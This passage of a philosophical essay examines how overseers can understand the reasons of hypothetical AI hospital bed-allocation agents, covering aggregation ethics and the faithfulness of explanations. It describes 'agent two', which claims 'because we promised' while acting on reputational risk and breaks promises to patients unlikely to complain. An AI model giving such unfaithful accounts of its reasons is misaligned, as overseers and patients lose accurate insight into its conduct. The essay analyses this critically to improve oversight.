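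The total also doesn't show to whom the hospital owed the duty. Suppose nobody had promised A anything, but the hospital had agreed with an insurance company to reserve the bed for one of the company's customers, and A was next in line. A designer might subtract the same 5 for breaking this agreement. The scores would match the original case, but the insurer, not A, would be entitled to release the hospital from its commitment or to complain if the hospital broke it.

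A defender of expected utility can answer that the total hides all this but the calculation doesn't. If the agent logged its terms, the doctor would read "benefit 8, broken promise −5" and know that she had agent one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes models like this, in which an agent's utilities may come from aggregating subvalues. This is a good answer for an agent designed that way. An entry of 0 where she expected −5 would even suggest that something had cancelled the promise, and the designer could add a field for the person to whom the hospital made the promise.

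But expected utility theory does not require these entries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to a whole outcome, such as B getting the bed in breach of a promise. It does not specify how much of that utility is due to the promise, and there may be no definite amount. Brown, following G. E. Moore, warns against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, since two things that are good separately can be worse in combination. If an agent's utilities are not such sums, a log that divides each one into separate amounts misdescribes it.

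### Recording which reasons matter and how

Dietrich and List propose a way of representing moral theories that keeps the reasons as well as the verdicts. Their representation, called a reasons structure, consists of a function, N, that picks out which properties of the options matter in a given situation, and a weighing relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh or defeat which others. N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K. Option x is permissible in K if N(x, K) at least weakly outweighs N(y, K) for every available option y.

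Hospital agents one and three treat the same properties as relevant, how much the patient benefits and whether the option breaks a promise, but they weigh them differently. Agent one gives a broken promise a weight of −5 and adds this to the patient's benefit, while agent three ranks every set of properties that contains a broken promise below every set that does not. Agent two adds as agent one does, but it considers the expected loss of trust instead of the broken promise.

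The same framework can record whether a promise was outweighed or cancelled. When B's benefit is 12, giving him the bed has the property of breaking a promise, and the benefit outweighs it. When A has released the hospital, the option no longer has that property. A promise can also exist but not deserve to count, for instance because A's brother threatened the clerk who made it. One can make N leave the promise out whenever there was a threat, or let the weight of a promise depend on what accompanies it. Dietrich and List call a theory of the second sort holistic, and quote the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's example of a law against something that is nobody else's business, where an act's illegality may be a reason to do it, as a protest.

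A fixed ranking of options fails to capture properties that an option has only in relation to the situation. Schwarz, discussing Dietrich and List's work, notes that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, and politeness is not a feature of the biscuit. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest offered a big, a medium and a small piece of cake can politely take the medium one, but not if the big one is gone, because the medium one is then the biggest. No fixed ranking of the three pieces yields both verdicts, but a reasons structure does if politeness is a relevant property.

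Dietrich and List also give a medical example, adapted from the philosophers Larry Temkin and Alex Voorhoeve. The options are to cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. These produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Many people would treat the considerable impairment over the terminal illness, and the slight impairment over the considerable one, because the totals are higher, but would cure the young person rather than treat the slight impairment. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. Dietrich and List add disrespect as a relevant property. An option is disrespectful if someone loses far more by it than anyone would lose by some alternative. Treating the slight impairment is disrespectful only when the alternative is curing the terminal patient.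 With this property included, the weighing relation is transitive and yields all three choices.

An agent with one fixed utility for each treatment could not make those choices. Its designer could respond by counting "treating the slight impairment while someone dies" as a separate outcome. Dietrich and List show that this is always possible, since any pattern of verdicts fits some ranking if the description of each option includes the whole situation. But such a ranking is uninformative because it only lists the verdicts in another form.

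Their own method can degenerate in a similar way. If any property may count as relevant, so may "being this option in this situation", and an agent could give that as its reason for every choice. To exclude this, somebody has to restrict the list to properties that are natural or that people find significant, which requires judging what can be a reason. The framework also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will learn to whom a duty was owed. "Breaks a promise" and "breaks a promise to A" are both admissible properties, and the overseer learns this only if the designer chooses the second.

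Another difficulty is that more than one reasons structure usually fits the same verdicts. Dietrich and List compare this to how rival scientific theories can fit the same observations. A hospital that builds its agent around an explicit structure knows which one it has. If the agent learned from examples, the hospital can write down a structure that fits everything the agent has done, but that structure may still give the promise as the reason when the agent was responding to the risk of complaints. Varying the facts would expose that mistake, but it could not distinguish between two structures that give the same verdicts in every possible case.

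## Whether an aggregated utility can be a moral reason

Suppose B's benefit is 12, so agent one breaks the promise and gives B the bed, by a score of 7 to 6. Its log is accurate and itemised, so the doctor can follow the arithmetic. But she may still wonder whether "7 is more than 6" is a moral reason for giving the bed to B instead of A.

### Understanding, recognising and accepting a reason

People who want an AI system's reasons to "make sense" may mean any of three things. An overseer *understands* a reason if she knows what the consideration is and roughly when it would apply. She *recognises* it as moral if she thinks that kind of consideration can count morally, even if it counts for little here. She *accepts* it if she agrees that it justified the choice. "A's record came first in the list" is easy to understand, but hardly anyone would recognise it as a moral reason. Most people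 would recognise "we promised", but a doctor who thinks B's need mattered more would not accept it.

If control relies on an agent's reasons, the overseer has to understand them to foresee what the agent will do next. To check the tracking condition, which concerns moral reasons, she also has to recognise which of the agent's reasons are moral. Otherwise she could not tell a malfunction from a disagreement. Suppose the agent counts missed appointments against a patient. If she thinks they are morally irrelevant, she should have the agent repaired. If she thinks they are relevant but carry too much weight, she should take it up with the hospital.

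The doctor can have control without accepting the agent's reasons. A magistrate can apply a sentencing law that she would have voted against and fully understand what she is doing. If control required agreement, the doctor would lose control whenever she disagreed with the agent, which is when she most needs it. Whether anyone ought to accept a reason is part of the separate question of whether the allocation was justified. A will certainly ask that question, but a person can have control over an unjustified act, as the commander who orders an unlawful attack does.

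### The case for "this does the most good"

The reason "Giving the bed to B does the most expected good" seems easy to understand, at least if the agent's utilities measure how patients fare and don't just summarise its preferences. Doctors already weigh both the chance that a treatment will work and how much it would help.

The statement also seems easy to recognise as moral. For a utilitarian it is *the* moral reason, and most people who reject utilitarianism still think it matters how much good an action does. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many triage guidelines gave priority for scarce ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, with the stated aim of saving the most lives. Critics of how some guidelines treated older and disabled people argued that this reason was unfair or incomplete, but they did not deny that it was a moral reason.

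However, a total can combine different considerations or different people's benefits. In the case of A and B, it combines a benefit and a promise, while the two patients' benefits are compared but not added together. Now suppose there is no promise. A needs the bed for five days and would benefit by 6, while five other patients need it for one day each and would benefit by 2 each. An agent that adds up benefits will turn A away because the others' benefits total 10, although none of them needs the bed as much as he does. The best-known philosophical objections to aggregation are about cases like this.

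### Gains and losses in different lives

A woman can reasonably put up with the dentist today to avoid toothache next month, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if an impartial spectator felt everyone's desires as his own and were arranging a single life. But A and the five patients are different people, so their gains do not compensate him for the bed he loses. Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, reads this as an objection to how utilitarians justify their principle to each person, more than to the unequal policies it might support. On this reading, utilitarians treat people as containers for satisfaction, whereas ordinary morality lets each person demand a justification that makes sense from her own point of view.

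A utilitarian can deny that she ever thought of society as one large person. She may have begun with the idea that A and each of the five matter equally, and then asked what to do when she could not help them all. Peter Railton (1984), in a footnote to *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, writes that consequentialists have their own notion of respect for persons, on which everyone's good has an equal claim on us. The utilitarian can also agree that nobody compensates A if he is denied the bed, since nobody compensates the five if he gets it. Rawls's point about compensation is true of whoever loses, so it does not by itself determine who should get the bed.

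### Whether the numbers count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a drug that could save either David, a dying man who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. If they were all strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, because this gives each of the six an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

In one of Taurek's arguments, David owns the drug and would do nothing wrong by taking it himself. If David may put his own survival first, Taurek argues, then anyone with no special obligation to the other five may also put David's survival first, and is not required to save the five. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David is only permitted to save *himself*. Perhaps I may save my own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that I may save one stranger's arm rather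 than another stranger's life. This reply is especially convincing for a hospital's AI agent, which has no life of its own to put first.

Taurek's other argument is about what "worse" means. If somebody told David that five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" His death is worse for him, and theirs is worse for each of them, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek says he cannot give a satisfactory account of what it means for an outcome to be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. If he is right, an overseer cannot even understand "this does the most good" when the good consists of separate benefits to several people.

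Parfit answers that a woman might reasonably think fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, although she would never feel all fifty at once. We use "more suffering" in the same sense when we add up different people's pains, and Taurek does not deny that we can compare one person's pain with another's. That leaves Taurek with the moral claim that harms to different people do not together make an outcome worse, which Parfit also rejects: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

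Parfit seems to be right that the sum is intelligible. But he points out that someone who is not a consequentialist could relieve one person's agony before any number of minor pains and still admit that the minor pains together are a worse outcome. The urgency of a person's claim need not match the badness of the outcome. An agent's log could therefore correctly record that the five patients' benefits add up to 10, and A might still have the first claim to the bed. Someone can also value a coin toss without ignoring numbers. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that when the choice is between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, the value of giving everyone an equal chance may outweigh the value of saving one more.

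### Justification to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made a test out of the idea that an action should be justifiable to each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only on their own behalf, so they cannot pool their objections. A would lose 6 if the five got the bed, while each of them would lose only 2 if he got it, so by this test A should get the bed if nothing else matters.

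The test is harder to apply when the losses are equal. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth is on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before they drown. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left behind, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Many contractualists want to avoid this conclusion. Some imagine one of the five objecting that a coin toss would be fair if she were alone on her rock, but that tossing a coin now treats the other four as though they were not there. Each of those four can complain that the lifeguard has ignored her, without adding her claim to anyone else's.

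Parfit later described a case in which refusing to add up people's claims seems clearly wrong. A woman called Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless we help. We can let Blue alone live to 70, or let everyone, including her, live to 35. Blue's interest in the extra decades is much greater than anyone else's interest in five years, so if we compare people one at a time, we should give the whole benefit to her. Contractualists can accept this result, but few people will find it plausible. They could instead let people object to a principle because its results are worse overall. Parfit argued that the best version of contractualism allows such objections and therefore reaches the same conclusions as a form of consequentialism. Scanlon replied that the change would make the theory much more demanding.

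Blue's case supports adding, and A's case against the five supports comparing people one at a time. Someone convinced by both will want an overseer to see which individual gains make up a total. A log that reads "10 against 6" does not show whether one patient would gain 10 or five would gain 2 each, and on Scanlon's view that difference can decide who should get the bed.

### One thought too many

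Bernard Williams objected to the kind of thinking that moral theories seem to require. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes, a man can rescue only one of two people, and one of them is his wife. She might hope that his motivating thought is simply that she is his wife. If he also thinks that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has had "one thought too many". The objection assumes that the rescue should express his concern for her, and that checking it against general principles interferes with this. It applies to utilitarianism if people are supposed to use the theory to make decisions, not only to judge them afterwards.

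*The Alienation Objection* describes two replies. In Railton's, a "sophisticated consequentialist" tries to live in the way that does the most good, which may mean rarely thinking in those terms, so he just saves his wife. The other reply is that caring about the general good can include caring directly about particular people, so he need not think of her as a contribution to a total. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton's reply fails because relationships differ in their governing conditions as well as their motives. Someone who would end a friendship as soon as it stopped producing the most good is arguably not much of a friend, even if he never thinks about that condition.

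Unlike the husband in Williams's example, the hospital's agent has no personal attachments, and patients would be alarmed to learn that it had favourites. In a public institution, checking whether a preference is permissible is usually a safeguard. Williams's objection is more relevant to the promise. A might have hoped that "we promised" would be reason enough, but agent one keeps its promise to him only if B's benefit is no more than 11. This limit is also a governing condition, and A would not learn of it on a day when the agent kept its promise.

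Railton's reply suggests another design. A hospital might install agent three, which never weighs a promise against a benefit, because its managers believe hospitals do more good in the long run if patients can rely on them. The agent's reason for keeping the bed for A would then be the promise, and the hospital's reason for having such an agent would be the total. If B's family asked why he was turned away, the doctor could truthfully give either reason, but a full answer would include both.

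### What the doctor could tell A and B

In the original case the agent keeps the bed for A, and the doctor has to explain this to B. He would learn very little from being told "The total was 6 against 3". She could tell him that he would have benefited somewhat more, but that the hospital had promised the bed to A and the difference was not large enough to justify breaking its word. B can understand this and recognise it as a moral reason. He may not accept it, but he can dispute it by saying, for example, that the doctors have underestimated his need or that the hospital should not promise beds at all. Taurek could accept the explanation, since he allows that a contract or promise can create a special obligation to one person.

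If B's benefit is 12 and the agent breaks the promise, the doctor can tell A that B stood to lose twice as much as he did. She has not added anyone's benefits together, so neither Taurek's worry about sums nor Scanlon's ban on pooling applies. But A can also complain that he relied on what the hospital told him. He could reasonably reject a rule that let the hospital break its word whenever somebody else would benefit slightly more, since nobody could make plans around such promises. If the rule instead required the hospital to keep its promise even when B would die as a result, B could reasonably reject it. Both might accept a rule between these two, such as agent one's rule of breaking a promise only for a much larger benefit. A weighted sum can therefore implement a policy that is justifiable to each patient, although the doctor would justify it by comparing what each of them stood to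 lose.

She also owes A an apology. Williams argued that when two moral demands conflict, the one a person does not act on still applies, so it makes sense to regret not meeting it.

In the case of the five short-stay patients, she would have to tell A that none of them needed the bed as much as he did, but that together they would benefit more. He could understand that, and he would probably recognise it as a moral consideration, but Rawls, Taurek and Scanlon give him grounds for rejecting it as a justification. Their objections therefore show that a total over several people can leave a patient without a justification he has reason to accept, but they do not show that an aggregated utility cannot be a moral reason.

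### Whether machines can act for the right reasons

All this assumes that an agent can act for a reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that machines cannot, as part of a case against autonomous weapons. One of their objections is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. The other would apply even to a machine that never made a moral mistake. They think machines can't believe that a consideration counts in favour of an action, or even find it salient, and some leading accounts say that acting for a reason involves at least one of these attitudes.

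Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, and more so about a policy of recruiting thousands like him. Purves and colleagues think there is always a serious moral reason against letting a machine make life-and-death decisions, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

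The objection about rules is weaker against systems that learn from examples, since nobody needs to write the rules down. But without written rules to consult, it is harder to find the system's reasons and oversee it. Some people reject machine morality because machines lack consciousness or emotions. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* (2016) questions whether these arguments are sound, and points out that Plato and Kant thought emotion clouds moral reasoning.

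The objection about attitudes may be correct, but an overseer can use a less demanding notion of a reason. The doctor can investigate whether the agent responds to the promise itself or only to the risk of complaints, without first establishing whether it believes or cares about anything.

A further reply draws on Scanlon, who thinks an agent's intentions do not determine whether an action is permissible. Suppose a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. If a doctor may give him the drug, she may do so even if her motive is to inherit his money, though we will think much worse of her. Similarly, a machine with no motives could still do what is permissible. Scanlon allows that intentions help us predict what someone will do, and this probably explains much of the unease about the sociopath, who may stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching.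 The agent that keeps promises only to avoid complaints might do the same.

Some of the unease may remain even if the machine is perfectly predictable. Contractualists allow people to object to how a principle treats them as well as to the burdens it places on them, so B could object to having his life depend on a machine that doesn't care about him. The hospital could reply that his life matters to the people who chose the agent and are responsible for it. Whether or not B accepts that reply, his objection applies equally to an agent that adds up benefits and an agent that follows a list of duties. He is objecting to any machine making the decision, so his objection does not show that aggregated utilities are worse than other reasons.

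### Overseers who disagree about morality

Suppose the doctor on the day shift is a utilitarian, and the doctor on the night shift thinks promises bind people whatever the consequences. Both recognise the promise to A and B's medical need as morally relevant, though they explain the promise's importance differently. They would probably also agree that harm, consent and equal treatment matter. Most overseers would therefore recognise many of the same reasons, but they would disagree about others, such as a patient's age or whether he caused his own illness. A doctor who agreed with Taurek would even deny that the number of people helped is a reason. If a reason counted only when every overseer recognised it, one doctor with unusual views could rule out a consideration that nearly everybody else thinks important.

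The doctors could also agree on the whole list and still disagree about whether a promise is worth 5 points or 50. People may be unable to agree on which principles to accept. Thomas Nagel has suggested that, in the world as it is, any principle about helping the poor may be open to reasonable rejection, by the rich because it demands too much or by the poor because it demands too little.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes and can be justified publicly to people with different values. In their view, it is not enough for a system to follow its users' intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these standards give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and do not provide the right kind of justification. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts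 for artificial intelligence?* that impartial deliberation could identify such principles.

A hospital might ask a panel of patients, doctors and members of the public to decide which benefits count and when they should outweigh a promise. The night doctor could then tell a family that she would have decided differently but the agent followed the hospital's rule, and explain how the panel chose it. This fits well with the idea that an overseer can be in control without accepting the agent's reasons.

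But people also disagree about which procedures are fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, which draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that this gives a moral reason to introduce some randomness into algorithmic decisions. If the strengths of A's and B's claims were their benefits of 6 and 8, a lottery in those proportions would give A a 3 in 7 chance and B a 4 in 7 chance. Others would say the stronger claim should always win. The panel would have to settle this, and whoever set it up would already have made some decisions about fairness by choosing its members and voting rule.

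A fair procedure also cannot turn just any consideration into a moral reason. If the panel voted to give beds to the hospital's donors first, the doctor would understand the rule and could explain where it came from. She should still refuse to recognise a donation as a moral reason for giving someone a bed, so she needs some moral judgement of her own, however good the procedure is.

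## When an explanation by reasons is faithful

A doctor who recognises a promise as a moral reason still has to find out whether the agent acted because of it. If it didn't, the explanation "because we promised" may satisfy B's family but will mislead the doctor when she tries to predict how the agent will treat the next patient.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of explanations of machine-learning systems. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. They describe systems with an extra component that writes a sentence about each decision. Engineers train this component on human-written explanations, so it learns what such explanations sound like, but nothing in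 the training ties its sentences to the process that made the decision.

A hospital could easily build such a component from a thousand past allocations and doctors' notes on them. Doctors tend to write "we had promised him the bed" when there is a promise on record, so the component would learn to do the same. It would still do this if the hospital replaced the agent with one that gave every bed to the first name on the list.

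Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on faithfulness. An implausible explanation at least gives people a reason to check it. For example, the doctor would call an engineer if the log read "because A's surname has six letters".

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. That standard may be unrealistically high, and they think a graded notion would be more useful in practice.

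### What people report about their own choices

Human explanations often don't meet that standard either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

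Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will even explain choices they did not make. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

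The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgement often works similarly, with a quick intuition first and a search for reasons afterwards. In one of his cases, a brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people condemn them, citing the risk of birth defects. When reminded of the contraception, they drop that reason and look for another. They keep the judgement even if they find none.

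The people who gave these explanations were sincere, but they had reconstructed their reasons after the fact. The experiments show that an explanation can be fluent, sincere and false, so an AI agent could give an unfaithful explanation without anything like an intention to deceive. They don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, since the researchers picked situations in which the real influence was hard to notice. Somebody who says she took an umbrella because of the forecast is probably right.

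### Three tests for "because we promised"

Nobody can directly observe how a complex model decides, so researchers judge faithfulness by indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their verdicts can vary between tasks and models, and how to validate them remains an open problem. In the hospital-bed case the calculations are known, so one can see what different standards would pick up. Three are worth separating:

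- *The term test*: the reason appears as a term in the calculation that produced the choice.
- *The difference test*: the choice changes when the reason changes and nothing else does.
- *The prediction test*: somebody who knows the explanation can predict what the system will do in new cases.

Agent one subtracts 5 for a broken promise, while agent two subtracts the loss of trust it expects if people find out, which also comes to 5. Both keep the bed for A by a score of 6 to 3. Suppose both then report that they did so "because we promised".

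Agent one passes the term test because its calculation contains an entry of −5 for breaking the promise. Agent two fails it. The promise is among its inputs, since it has to look up whether the hospital promised anything before it can estimate the chance of discovery, but the promise has no weight of its own in the total. The entry that lowers B's score is for lost trust.

The difference test is easy to misapply. If the doctor deletes the promise, both agents give the bed to B by 8 to 6 and seem to pass, but she has also removed the risk to the hospital's reputation. To change only the promise, she needs a case with no promise but the same risk. Suppose A's brother has told the local newspaper that the hospital gave its word, which is false but hard to disprove, so the expected loss of trust is still 5. Agent one gives the bed to B. Agent two keeps it for A, 6 to 3, although nobody promised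 him anything.

For the prediction test, imagine a hundred future cases with the same benefits, where the hospital has always promised the bed to the patient who would benefit less. In ninety of them the chance of discovery is 0.5. In the other ten the promised patient is unconscious and has no family, and the chance of discovery is 0.1. A doctor who believes the explanation "because we promised" will expect the agent to keep all hundred promises. She will be right every time about agent one. Agent two will keep ninety promises and break the other ten, each by 7 to 6. Her predictions about agent two will be right 90 per cent of the time, but all the errors will involve patients who cannot complain.

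Agent one's explanation is also incomplete. A doctor who hears only "because we promised" won't expect agent one to break its promise when B's benefit is 12. The explanation faithfully gives the agent's reason but omits a limit on it, so it makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The tests can also disagree about agent one. Suppose A would benefit by 9 instead of 6. Agent one keeps the bed for him by 9 to 3, but it would have done so without the promise too, by 9 to 8. The promise therefore passes the term test but fails the difference test. The most accurate report would be that the agent counted the promise and that A would have got the bed anyway.

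In the original case, agent two's sentence gives a good moral reason to keep the bed for A, the promise, but that reason is not what moved the agent. A faithful explanation, though much less appealing to give a patient, would be "because people might have found out".

The promise was among the causes of what agent two did, since without it there would have been no risk, but that makes it a merely explanatory reason. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of whether explainable AI should be modelled on explanatory or motivating reasons. It takes an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which Peter has betrayed John and John knows it. The fact that John knows explains what he does, but the reason John himself would give is that Peter betrayed him. A doctor who wants to know how agent two treats promises needs to know which consideration it weighed, rather than a cause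 further back.

Any test the doctor uses must be one the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this requirement and cites earlier research on methods whose output stays the same even after someone randomises the model's weights. Such a method cannot be explaining the model. The doctor could connect the component that writes the explanations to an agent that allocates beds at random, and check whether it still produces "because we promised" whenever a promised patient happens to get a bed. If it does, the sentence comes from the hospital's records and not from the agent. If it doesn't, she has ruled out one source of error, but would still need to compare the explanation's predictions with what the agent does when she changes the facts.

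### An attribution that misleads

Many explanation tools give each fact a number for its contribution to the output. A popular choice is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members. When applied to a decision, a fact's Shapley value is how much adding that fact changes the output, averaged over every possible order of adding the facts one at a time.

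Suppose the hospital refines agent one so that the penalty of 5 applies only if the hospital has promised the bed to A and A has not released it from the promise. There are four possible situations.

| Has the hospital promised? | Has A released it? | Penalty for giving the bed to B |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | −5 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |

When both facts are present, adding the promise first changes the score by −5, and then adding the release changes it by +5. If the release is added first, neither fact changes the score. Each fact's Shapley value is its average change over the two orders, which is −2.5 for the promise and +2.5 for the release.

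The agent subtracted nothing for the promise, because the release had cancelled it. The release was not a reason in B's favour either, since without a promise it would have made no difference. But a doctor who reads "promise −2.5, release +2.5" will naturally conclude, wrongly, that the promise counted against giving B the bed and that something equally strong offset it.

An agent that really did weigh two reasons could produce the same report. It might subtract 2.5 for a broken promise and add 2.5 if B has waited longer than A. When both facts are present, the Shapley values are −2.5 for the promise and +2.5 for the wait, and here they describe the calculation exactly. Only this second hospital has broken a promise, but the two reports contain the same numbers, so a doctor who had only the numbers could not tell which situation she was in.

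The two values correctly add up to zero, the facts' joint effect, as Shapley's method requires. But one number for each fact cannot show that one fact stopped another from counting. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) found a similar fault in counterfactual explanations, which could not show Herbert whether the bribe cancelled the credit for Yale or counted against April.

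A better report would give the effect of the promise alone (−5), the effect of the release alone (0), and the adjustment when both are present (+5). The doctor could then see that the release has no effect by itself but removes the whole effect of the promise. This takes four runs of the agent, one for each combination of the two facts. Twenty facts would have over a million combinations, so somebody has to judge which facts might cancel which. If the hospital designs the agent itself, it can avoid this problem by having the agent log "promise cancelled by release".

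### Whether AI systems have reasons

Asking for the reasons of agents one and two is fairly easy, because their designers wrote the considerations into the sum. A neural network instead learns millions of numerical settings from examples, and there may be no entry for promises among them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has reasons that an explanation could report.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks it makes sense to say so. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to see whether this makes its behaviour easier to predict. This works well for a chess computer. If you assume it knows the rules and wants to win, you can narrow twenty or thirty legal moves to a handful without reading any code. Zerilli claims that something can play the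 same role in predicting a machine as a belief plays in predicting a person, not that machines literally have beliefs.

One of his examples is a network that scores the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Suppose it behaves as if it believed that people over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk. Then one can predict its score for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence is rated 7. Such rules can be much simpler than the system. Researchers could predict the results of one real risk-assessment tool, which used 137 variables, from just a person's age and number of previous convictions.

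Zerilli concludes that a brief explanation that allows accurate predictions is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, even if it doesn't match the internal process. For example, when councillors ban tall buildings and say they wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities, people assess that reason without examining the councillors' brains. He thinks the same standard should apply to machines and people unless there is a special reason for a stricter one, because machines are taking over jobs from people and human brains are just as hard to interpret.

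Zerilli in effect keeps the prediction test and drops the term test, even though this means accepting some explanations that are somewhat misleading. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, but does not use race itself. Zerilli allows that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Agent two's explanation, "Because we promised", is of this kind. It predicts well because promises and reputational risk usually go together, but it fails when they don't.

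It would also mislead people trying to fix the system. An engineer who believed that the model used race would look for a race field to delete and find none. A hospital that believed agent two valued promises might try to increase the weight it gives them, but there is no such weight. Zerilli agrees that people need deeper explanations to prevent malfunctions and improve a system. This concession matters a lot for overseers, since preventing malfunctions is much of their job.

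He also assumes that machine-learning systems have no hidden motives. In his view, a parole officer might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release and give other reasons to hide it, but a classifier is too simple to do this. That assumption is reasonable for a classifier. But agent two is also simple, and it keeps promises out of concern for reputation while reporting a moral reason. It can do this simply because its explanation doesn't match the calculation behind its decision.

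*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the claim that human and AI decision-making are equally opaque. One difference is that giving a reason can change what a person does next. A doctor who tells a family "we keep our promises here" may find it harder to break her next promise, so her statement can become more accurate after she has made it. A component that only writes notes about an agent's decisions has no such effect on the agent. This doesn't make the shoppers' explanations of their stocking choices accurate, but it gives people some grounds for relying on the reasons humans give, and they lack those grounds with most explanation tools.

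Baum and colleagues agree with Zerilli that AI systems can have reasons, but they want an explanation to cite what the system actually relied on, not a confabulation. They see several obstacles. The system may have learned to do its task without anything that resembles reasoning, as people sometimes know how to do something without being able to state what they know. Its reasoning may be spread over a great many numbers. Or people may extract the reasoning but still find it too complicated, or too foreign to human concepts, to follow.

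Baum and colleagues suggest approximating the original system with a simpler one, to which people can properly attribute reasons and which gives roughly the same recommendations for similar cases. They follow the example of LIME, a tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex one's behaviour on nearby inputs. LIME revealed that the wolf classifier's answers depended on snow. If a system has no reasoning process, Baum and colleagues would still interpret its behaviour from outside.

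That last step is in tension with the ban on confabulation. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.5 in every case the hospital has on file. A simple model that takes the patient's benefit and subtracts 5 for a broken promise will then match agent two perfectly. Anyone who relies on the model will attribute agent one's reason to agent two, and nothing in the hospital's files will reveal the mistake. The approximation becomes trustworthy only if its builder applies the difference test by including cases in which reputational risk varies independently of whether a promise is broken.

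In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects both Zerilli's position and that of Baum and colleagues. He sorts philosophical accounts of reason explanations into two families. On causal or dispositional accounts, an explanation by reasons describes states that produce the action or dispose the agent towards it. But somebody who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to that attitude. On interpretative accounts, such an explanation shows what seemed to favour the decision from the decision-maker's perspective. Anyone who offers one must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the decision right, and to assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the tools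 for explaining them don't meet these requirements either. He would call the tools' outputs causal explanations, or something similar, because talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on the systems too much.

His point about further questions applies even to agent one, which is not a black box. If the doctor asks why a promise should matter to the agent, the answer is that somebody entered a 5. The hospital's managers could explain why patients should be able to rely on the hospital's word, but that would be their reason for building the agent this way.

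Baum and colleagues can reply that they use "motivating reason" loosely and never attributed such attitudes to the system. The doctor may not need to decide who is using the word correctly. "The record of a promise lowered B's score by 5" is a causal explanation, and she can learn from it everything about agent one that she would learn from "because we promised", plus the weight. This explanation can pass or fail the same three tests.

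Graff cares more about her practical warning than about the definition. A person who says "because we promised" usually considers herself bound by the promise, and would feel she owed A something if she had to break it. Agent one won't apologise to A or save him the next free bed unless someone builds that in. People who hear it give reasons may assume that it will, and the experiments on written rationales suggest that fluent explanations already discourage checking. The hospital could reduce the risk by wording its logs in causal terms and letting doctors talk to families about promises.

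### When a system responds robustly to reasons

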